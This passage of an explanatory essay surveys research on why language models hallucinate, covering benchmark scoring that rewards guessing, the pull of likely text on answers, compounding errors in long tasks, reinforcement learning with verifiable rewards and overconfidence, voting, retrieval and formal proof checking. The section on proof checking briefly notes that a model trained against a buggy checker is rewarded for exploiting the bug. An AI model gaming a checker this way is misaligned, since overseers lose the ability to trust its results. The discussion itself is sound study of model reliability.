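The last row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal, so every model gets at least one question wrong. With infinitely many models and questions, one can choose the correct answers so that each model gets infinitely many wrong. No amount of training prevents this, because the list can include every model at every stage of its training.

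This argument defines the correct answers as whatever the models didn't output. That is legitimate in a proof that no model can learn every possible set of correct answers. But the answers we care about are fixed and don't depend on what a model outputs. There are only about 200 countries, so a program can store a table of their capitals, and the proof doesn't rule out a model that gets them all right.

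The argument does apply to questions that exceed a model's computing power. Xu and colleagues list several, such as writing out every string of length n that uses only two letters. There are eight such strings when n is 3, and more than a thousand trillion when n is 50. Another is deciding whether one statement in first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do in every case. Some of these questions have definite answers, so this is a real limit on what a model can answer correctly, though calculators and people are limited in the same way.

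*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a later version of the argument with a request to write a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of writing. Whatever the model writes will be wrong. A person given the same request would also fail, but that wouldn't be evidence that the person is unsure of the capital of France.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's computing power, that it doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, and that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate. They still conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real models, because their formal world is part of the real one. That conclusion follows only if "eliminate" means getting every computable question right, which is far more than anyone needs from a chatbot.

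Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but question its practical importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong, if people hardly ever ask those questions. For example, suppose someone picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are above 20, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a million. (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, use a similar distinction in another formal model, where a system can go on making errors forever while their share of its output falls to zero.)

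Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough correct training data, a suitable training method can push the probability of an error below any chosen level. This holds whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question. Their method is to memorise the answers to all short questions and accept errors on the long ones, which are rare.

This could take far more data than anyone could collect. "What is the capital of France?" is 30 characters long, and an alphabet of 27 characters allows about 10⁴³ strings of that length. Suzuki and colleagues use the model to show that diagonalisation puts no minimum on how often a model is wrong, and don't suggest building it. If a real model often makes mistakes, the cause must be its data, its training or the computing power available to it.

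### Why models still guess after post-training

Developers could presumably use post-training to teach a model to avoid errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, as with Alexander's student. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a model doesn't know a birthday, a random date still has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

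"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give some, but its instructions may still rate an honest "I don't know" below a helpful-looking answer with factual errors. These scores matter even if developers never train directly on the tests, because developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods.

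SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about mostly obscure facts, shows what this does to a ranking. Two OpenAI models got the following results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate overall, but GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered, compared with 21% for o4-mini. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, and o4-mini's was 20.2%. GPT-5-mini scored lower on the ordinary test because it abstained on some questions, not because it could answer fewer of them correctly.

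The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one, which some school examinations have used: take away points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability q of being correct, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when q is above t. A model that wants the best score should answer if it is more than t confident, and otherwise abstain.

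| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if q = 0.80 | Expected score if q = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19.00 | −1.00 |

The threshold stays below 1 however large the penalty is, so a model scored this way doesn't need a probability of exactly 1 before it answers.

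Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state its scoring rule, which they call an *open rubric*. A model could then decide when to guess, like a student who knows how an exam will be marked. Without a stated rule, the model has to estimate the penalty for a mistake, and no single policy for guessing is best for every possible penalty.

They tested the idea by running four frontier models on SimpleQA with and without a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answered each question twice, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and if not, it abstained. In the table, the number before each arrow is the ordinary model's average score, and the number after it is the score with the consistency check:

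| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy (the first column) for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. With a stated penalty of 1, the check improved all four scores.

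The gains in the middle column are less impressive than they look. The prompt there stated that there was no penalty, so abstaining made no sense, and the researchers used the check to have the model choose the better of its two answers instead. A second attempt at a question would probably help a little anyway.

The experiment also didn't train any models on the new scores. It shows that a penalty would make this particular check look worthwhile to developers, but it doesn't show that changing the benchmarks would produce models that hallucinate less. The models were told about the penalty and abstained more as it rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four ordinary models still had average scores below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

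## Does the likelihood of an answer's wording matter when a rule fixes the answer?

The minimum error rate for unfamiliar birthdays doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a rule fixes the answers. But training on text could still affect how often a model gets arithmetic right. If a model has only the probability of text about a claim, as premise 2 holds, it should do better when the correct answer is common in text, even though how common an answer is doesn't affect whether it is correct.

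McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, made this prediction and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (Autoregression here means predicting each token from the ones before it.)

### Why a text predictor should lean towards common answers

Given some input, a text predictor looks for the output with the highest probability, P(output | input). By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximises

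P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the input fits the output, and the second measures how common the output is in text generally. If a rule fixes the answer, the first factor is 0 for every wrong answer, so the second shouldn't matter. But a trained network only approximates the first factor, so a few wrong answers usually keep values above 0, and the second factor then helps decide among the remaining answers. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a good predictor of text should behave roughly as if it calculated these two factors, not that models actually do so.

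Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks how many letters are in a list of 29, and the model has narrowed the answer down to 29 or 30. If 30 is ten times as common in text, the odds start at 10 to 1 against the right answer, and the evidence from the list has to outweigh them:

| How strongly the list favours 29 over 30 | Probability of 29 |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.23 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.91 |
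| 10,000 to 1 | 0.999 |

A system that always picks the most probable answer would say 30 until the evidence from the list favoured 29 by more than ten to one. So the better a model counts, the less the common answer influences it.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

In 2023, GPT-4 counted more accurately when the correct answer was a common number. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. Larger numbers are harder to count to, so McCoy and colleagues compared common numbers with the numbers one or two above and below them, which gave both groups the same average size. GPT-4 was still much more accurate on the common numbers.

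The same pattern appeared in other tasks with a fixed rule, such as the rot-13 cipher, in which each letter stands for the one 13 places away in the alphabet. The likely answers were sentences from a news site, and the unlikely ones were scrambled strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

| Task | GPT-4's accuracy, likely answers | GPT-4's accuracy, unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
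| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The mistakes also fit the derivation. When the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence so that it ended "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Over a set of such sentences, it produced the expected word more often than the word actually encoded.

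The clearest evidence comes from comparing encoding and decoding in a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting forward 13 places gives the same result as shifting back 13, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the output was ordinary English and 21% of the time when the output was encoded text.

GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. In a test of two formulas with the same correct answers, it got 44% right when multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but none right when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

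These results support the modest reading of premise 2, that the likelihood of text affects what a model gets right. They are much harder to reconcile with the view that a model relies only on likelihood. A scrambled string of a dozen words has almost no chance of appearing in ordinary text, so GPT-4 could hardly have produced the right one 13% of the time without working out much of it from the code. It seems to have applied the rule imperfectly and filled the gaps with likely words.

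McCoy and colleagues chose tasks hard enough for GPT-4 to make mistakes, and they mostly asked for the answer without any working. They explicitly claim only that unlikely answers are harder for models to produce, not that they are impossible.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1. Its accuracy at decoding the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It did almost as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 had done on the most likely, but there was still a 45-point gap between o1's own scores on the two.

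The difference between common and rare tasks shrank much more. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on both. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer request, with 99.9%. It still wrote far more reasoning for the second kind, so the rare task apparently took more work. A gap in accuracy reappeared on a harder sorting test that used only words beginning with "i".

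McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the remaining effect of likelihood. The reasoning is itself generated text, so it may lean towards likely wording. The model may also favour chains of reasoning that lead to a familiar answer.

Tests of more recent models show that familiar text isn't always easier. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gave eight open models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, tasks such as counting the characters in a string. The main tasks used both English words and random strings of the same lengths. Only 25 of the 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier.

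They attribute this to tokenization. The tokenizer usually splits an English word into a few tokens averaging about 3.2 characters each, and a random string into shorter ones averaging about 1.9. The model receives a number for each token, not its letters, so it gets more information about the spelling of a random string. This doesn't contradict McCoy and colleagues, who expected the likelihood of the input to matter less than that of the answer. But it means a model can fail a simple counting task for a reason unrelated to how common the answer is.

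### Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK

Letter counting also shows why writing out the working helps. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out, checked each letter and answered correctly. Even older models spell well. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words. Once the model has written D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K, it can process the letters one at a time as separate pieces of text. It then only has to check whether each letter is a D and keep count, and the final count is the answer.

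When the model writes out its working, it still predicts one token at a time, but it predicts from different text. Although "1" may be an unlikely continuation of the question, it is a very likely continuation of a correct count that has reached the final K with a total of one. In the Bayesian derivation, the working makes the evidence for the right answer so strong that it hardly matters how common the alternatives are.

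Working through the steps can matter even more on harder problems. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes a mathematics question whose answer is 211. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 skip its reasoning by starting its reply with "The answer is:", it consistently gave numbers between 15 and 25.

Reasoning doesn't help with every task. In tests by Larni and colleagues, models without reasoning counted the characters correctly in 46% of English words of six or more tokens, and models with reasoning did so in 75%, though the two groups didn't consist of the same models. But turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95% to 89%. The best model succeeded less than 7% of the time at copying out the text between two character positions in a long document. All eight models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

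Some small models don't seem to count at all. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that several open models did little better than chance at counting letters, and that the Gemma and Qwen versions nearly always gave the same answer, usually "1". A model that answers "1" every time would be right about the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but only by luck. Its answer would be a guess in the ordinary sense, and premise 5 describes such guesses well. Premise 5 doesn't describe DeepSeek-R1's answer, which is also "1" but depends on the letters in the word.

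A correct answer to a famous question can therefore be poor evidence that a model can count. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), by November 2025 the leading models correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry" but still made mistakes on slight variations of the question. Gemini failed when the word had an extra R and the question included a distracting remark in brackets. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. Its examples were selected from a few attempts, so they show that such failures happened but not how often.

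### Do small errors multiply?

Writing out the working may create a problem, because a long solution has many places to go wrong. If p is the accuracy per step, the chance of getting t steps right in a row is pᵗ.

At 0.999 per step, a model would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, note that people usually take this formula as bad news about long tasks, but that it also makes small improvements very valuable:

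| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Length at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 6,931 steps |
| 0.99999 | 99% | 69,314 steps |

The formula relies on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues adopt only for illustration and compare to those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. One is that the model never recovers from a mistake. If it instead catches 99% of its errors and redoes those steps, a first-attempt accuracy of 0.999 per step leaves about one uncorrected error in 100,000 steps. The chance of completing 1,000 steps then rises from 37% to about 99%, although the model's first attempts are no more accurate.

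The other assumption is that every step has the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others. Without it, an average accuracy of 0.999 is compatible with almost any success rate. For a task with 1,000 steps, 99.9% of attempts succeed if one attempt in 1,000 goes wrong at every step and the rest are perfect, but none succeed if every attempt fails only at the same single step.

### Running totals and a threshold for errors

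Sinha and colleagues tested the formula by giving models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user named one word and the model added that word's number to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got fewer than half of its attempts right by the 15th turn. An accuracy of 0.99 per step would have given 86%, so accuracy fell faster than multiplying the per-step accuracies would predict.

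Part of the reason was that accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer. The models also became less accurate after making mistakes. When the researchers replaced some earlier answers with wrong ones, the models made more errors in later turns, presumably because another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a run of wrong answers. This effect can't explain the first mistake in a conversation, but it makes recovery harder.

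Reasoning removed the second effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were just as accurate at the 100th turn when all their earlier answers had been wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Without it, the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six with 80% accuracy. With it, the longest sums at that accuracy were:

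| Model | Steps in a single turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If we apply the simple formula anyway, it gives an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and about one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are models from 2025, and Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about particular models, not properties of the architecture.

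Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that multiplying a constant accuracy fits real results badly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, including addition and reversing lists, with about 200,000 prompts. They propose that small errors build up inside the network as the task gets longer, and that the model outputs a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it simplifies to

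accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. Here it is with r at 0.0001, beside a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length | Constant error rate | Threshold formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

According to the threshold account, models make almost no errors on short tasks. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to the choice of a token at each step, which discards any internal error too small to change the choice. A model with a small internal error can still write "7", and the next step then starts from exactly "7".

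The formula fitted nearly all the tasks well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspected the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told it which method to use, the formula fitted. In another test, they had the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers by first turning them into polynomials, which label each digit with its place. It then did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt.

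### A million moves and a few hard ones

The longest of these experiments used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the small model GPT-4.1-mini to make every move correctly. Each call gave the model the strategy and the current position and asked for one move. For each move, the system collected answers until one was ahead by three votes.

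If the model averaged one error per 1,000 steps, its chance of finishing the puzzle without any correction would be less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. The method worked because the errors were rare and mostly independent. In a sample of 10,000 steps run twice, the model didn't get any step wrong both times.

Errors are less independent in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, where two rows of n pieces have to change places along a line. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, also gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time. Most moves were easy, but at some sizes GPT-5.2 got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. Voting doesn't help there, because the wrong answer wins the vote. So they had the model work out eight moves at a time when its answers disagreed, and combined predictions from neighbouring positions. These are GPT-5.2's success rates:

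| Pieces per side | Moves | One answer per move | With voting | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always failed the puzzle with 255 moves but nearly always solved the one with 288. If errors simply compounded with each move, the longer puzzle would have been harder. The result depended instead on whether the puzzle contained a move that GPT-5.2 usually got wrong, and the hard moves mostly differed between models.

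### Is there a fixed limit?

Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) that there is a limit, at least for a model reasoning without tools. They tested 12 models on problems that require keeping exact track of a changing state, such as rearranging a row of items. Accuracy fell below 50% once the shortest solution reached somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. GPT-4o solved 78% of 10-step problems and 34% of 30-step problems. A constant error rate per step would have given 47% at 30 steps, so its errors seem to have become more frequent in longer solutions. Further training on solutions of the best length improved accuracy by less than three percentage points, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence of a ceiling in the architecture.

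This is good evidence that long unaided reasoning can become less reliable with each step, and that more training of the same kind may not fix it. It is weaker evidence for a fixed limit on how long models can reason reliably, because these models had to find the right moves as well as keep track of the position, whereas Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. Guo and colleagues also calculate that models aren't limited on these problems by the total amount of information they can hold. They attribute the rising error rate to attention becoming less focused over a long text, but acknowledge that they haven't rigorously established the link. It is also hard to generalise from a limit of about 30 steps on one kind of problem when GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers.

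Pushkin and Abbé's results are more direct evidence against a fixed limit. GPT-5.2 went from never solving the 255-move puzzle to always solving it when it worked through the problem differently, with the same parameters and output function. Next-token prediction alone therefore can't have caused the limit.

Likely text does influence models' answers, though, and training a model to reason doesn't necessarily remove that influence, which persists in o1. Its size depends on the model, the task and how much working the model writes, so GPT-4's score of 17% when the answer was 29 is a poor guide to how another model would do if it counted item by item. The influence can cause mistakes when the right answer is an unusual number or a scrambled sentence, but it helps when the right answer is also the common one, as "Paris" is.

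## Can training for correctness, tools or proof checking supply certainty?

Premise 1, that training teaches a model to predict likely continuations of text, describes pretraining. It leaves out a later stage that rewards the model for reaching the correct answer. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1 with first showing that this stage could produce reasoning on a large scale. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 followed.

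### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to one question, a program checks each one, and training makes the answers that pass more probable and the others less so. The program might compare a final number with an answer key or run code against its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts this with learned rewards, where a second model, trained on human preferences, scores the answers. A program gives the same answer the same score every time and isn't affected by flattery, but this method only works for tasks that a program can check.

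A popular version of the method, which *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) sets out, adjusts each answer according to

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an adjustment of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The adjustment doesn't depend on how common an answer's wording is in human writing.

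If all eight answers are wrong, the standard deviation is 0 and the formula is undefined. *Know What You Know* (2026) notes that the software then sets every adjustment to 0. Training therefore doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. The adjustments are also 0 if all eight answers are right, but this does no harm.

Premise 1 is therefore out of date for models trained this way, because part of their training depends on whether an answer is right. (More precisely, it depends on whether the answer agrees with the key. A wrong key would push the model towards a wrong answer just as hard.)

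### Why the probabilities narrow

This training usually concentrates a model's probability on fewer responses. A model that assigns 50% probability to each of two correct responses is still right every time, so it earns the same reward as a model that always gives one of them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in offering a proof that the best possible solution always puts all the probability on a single correct response.

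The narrowing comes from how training gets there. Consider the simplest case, where training adjusts the logits of whole responses directly. The average push on the logit of response i is

pᵢ × (rᵢ − J),

where pᵢ is its probability, rᵢ is its reward (1 or 0), and J is the total probability of all the correct responses. Here is one training step with invented numbers:

| Response | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after |
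|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by method A | 0.40 | +0.16 | 0.47 |
| Correct, by method B | 0.20 | +0.08 | 0.22 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.31 |

Both correct responses become more probable, but training reinforces method A twice as much because the model already used it twice as often. Over many steps, method A's lead keeps growing, although the two methods are equally good.

Petrenko and colleagues derived a more general rule for entropy, the measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. Entropy falls when probable responses earn above-average rewards and rises when rare ones do. A pretrained model that is good at a task already produces mostly correct responses, so its entropy tends to fall.

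Whether that is a loss depends on what the model stops producing. According to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), falling entropy can mean that the model has dropped errors, redundant wording or valuable alternative solutions, and the overall figure doesn't show which. It also found that higher entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for better results. Petrenko and colleagues, however, found that models which kept more entropy throughout training tended to finish with higher accuracy. These findings are compatible, since a correlation across training runs allows for exceptions, but they make entropy a poor measure of whether training has gone well.

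Narrowing is harmless for a question like the capital of France, but on hard problems it can mean that a model solves fewer of them when it gets many attempts. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which training on checked answers improved a model's first attempt, but the original model solved more problems when both had many tries. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. With 20 independent attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve all ten. If training makes it solve six of them every time and the other four never, its first attempts succeed twice as often, but it solves only six however many attempts it gets.

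### Does this training harden wrong answers?

Training that rewards a model only for whether its answer is right does not encourage it to report doubt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the reward does not depend on whether the model answers at 51% or 99% confidence. Admitting ignorance doesn't help the model if it scores no higher than a wrong answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes models that declined to answer much less often after this training and gave confident wrong answers to some questions they had previously declined.

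Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98 during training. Its overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362, measured by a version of the expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy.

The training wasn't to blame in every experiment. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared two ways of training small Qwen3 models further. One was ordinary cross-entropy training on the letter of the correct option, and the other was reinforcement learning with written reasoning. These are the results for the smallest model on multiple-choice questions about common sense:

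| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 67.5% | 0.299 |
| After cross-entropy training | 68.6% | 0.074 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 0.244 |

The model's confidence was close to 1 both before and after reinforcement learning, so the ECE fell only because more of the answers were right. The 2026 paper *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports a similar pattern for stated confidence. On one mathematics test, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.2% after reinforcement learning and the ECE fell from 0.339 to 0.263.

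Yaldiz and colleagues also explain why the confidence was so high. They measured it as the token probability of the final letter, which the model writes after its reasoning. If the reasoning ends by choosing option C, "C" is almost certain to come next, whether the reasoning was good or bad. A token probability near 1 at that point shows that the model is copying its conclusion, and any doubt would have to appear earlier, in the reasoning.

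Changing the reward can remove much of the overconfidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence p and subtracts the Brier penalty from its reward. If the answer has a chance q of being correct, the expected reward is

q − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (p − q)².

The reward is highest when the model reports p = q, and it still grows as q grows, so it encourages both honesty and accuracy. On questions that required combining several facts, an OLMo-2 model trained this way was right 61.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.09, compared with 61.7% and 0.38 for the same model trained with the ordinary reward. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar tests, where ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.20.

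Ma and colleagues found that this combined reward lowered accuracy somewhat on the AIME problems. Their own method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Across five mathematics tests, it matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and lowered the ECE from the original model's 0.435 to 0.128. So training for correctness doesn't have to make a model overconfident, although the simplest version often fails to fix overconfidence or makes it worse.

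### Asking several times

A model can also get help from outside its parameters. The weakest kind is majority voting, where the software asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. If each of five independent answers has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.991.

Voting cuts the error rate from 10% to under 1%, and with eleven answers it would be about 0.03%. Everything depends on the word "independent", though. An accuracy of 90% can arise in different ways:

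| What the model does | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every question | 90% | 99.1% |
| Is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Has a 40% chance on every question and always makes the same mistake | 40% | 32% |

In the second row, the errors are the same every time, so adding votes doesn't remove them. In the third, voting makes errors more likely because the wrong answer is the more common one. Meyer and colleagues found a pattern similar to the second row in their trivia test, where models often gave the same wrong answer in every sample.

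Training on checked answers can move a model from the first row towards the second. It makes the model more likely to give its most common answer on the first attempt. Voting has a similar effect, so a model that has had a lot of this training may gain less from voting.

### Looking it up and working it out

Retrieval lets a model use information it doesn't have to remember. A search program finds documents related to the question, and the software adds them to the text the model reads. The answer depends on whether the source is right and whether the model reads it correctly. If the source is right 99.5% of the time and the model reads it correctly 98% of the time, about 97.5% of the answers will come from a correct reading of a correct source. Most of the errors will come from misreading, which a more accurate source wouldn't prevent.

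A source that was correct when published can also be out of date. Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022 and is now Astana again, so a model that accurately repeats a page from 2020 will give the wrong name. Still, retrieval provides a record of where a claim came from, which pretraining doesn't. A user who doubts the answer can open the page, see who published it and when, and look for a second source that didn't copy the first.

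For arithmetic, the model can pass the problem to a calculator or write a short program. The result is then exact, at least for whole numbers within the program's range, provided the model has posed the right problem. Suppose a coat costs €48 after a 20% discount, and a user asks for the original price. The right calculation is 48 ÷ 0.8, which gives €60. If the model instead adds 20% to the sale price, the calculator will correctly compute 48 × 1.2 as 57.60, but that is not the original price.

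The user can at least inspect the calculation, which is one line long, and someone who knows how discounts work can see what is wrong with it. When an answer comes straight from the network, a mistake could be anywhere in billions of multiplications.

### Proof checking

Proof checking goes further because it tests the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every step has to follow an exact rule. For instance, the rules allow "B" to follow from "A" and "if A, then B". A small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts the proof only if there are no gaps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts modern AI, which is "fuzzy and statistical", with Lean's checker, which applies its rules literally.

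A valid proof is valid however someone found it. It could come from a dream, a random string of symbols or a language model that gave each token a probability of 0.3. The following formula shows how little the finder's reliability matters. Suppose a fraction q of a model's attempts are valid, and the checker accepts every valid attempt and a fraction f of the invalid ones. The share of accepted proofs that are valid is

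q / [q + (1 − q)f].

If only one attempted proof in 1,000 is valid, and a referee accepts every valid proof and 1% of the invalid ones, about 9% of the accepted proofs are valid. If the referee accepts no invalid proofs, all the accepted proofs are valid, even though the model fails 999 times out of 1,000. With that referee, a bad model takes longer than a good one to find a valid proof, but its accepted proofs are just as reliable.

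Developers can use the same checker to reward a model during training. Metz, in *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?*, describes AI systems that learn to write better Lean proofs by trial and error. Errors in the checker then matter more, because f may change during training. If a bug lets some false proofs through, a model that happens to find it gets a reward for using it again.

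In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have shortcuts for calculating the determinant, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent can't be kept to a polynomial in the size of the table.

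Anthropic credits its proof to an internal research version of Claude. Both companies published Lean versions, and according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's. The proof's validity depends on the axioms and on each step following from earlier ones, not on the network's probabilities. Premise 5 would still make the proof a likely guess, because Claude is a next-token model.

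### From theorems to software

Proof checking can also settle questions about computer programs. Developers usually test a program by running it on many inputs. By the rule of three, a million random inputs without a crash would only show that the crash rate for inputs of that kind is at most about three in a million. An attacker, however, can choose inputs deliberately and needs only one that works.

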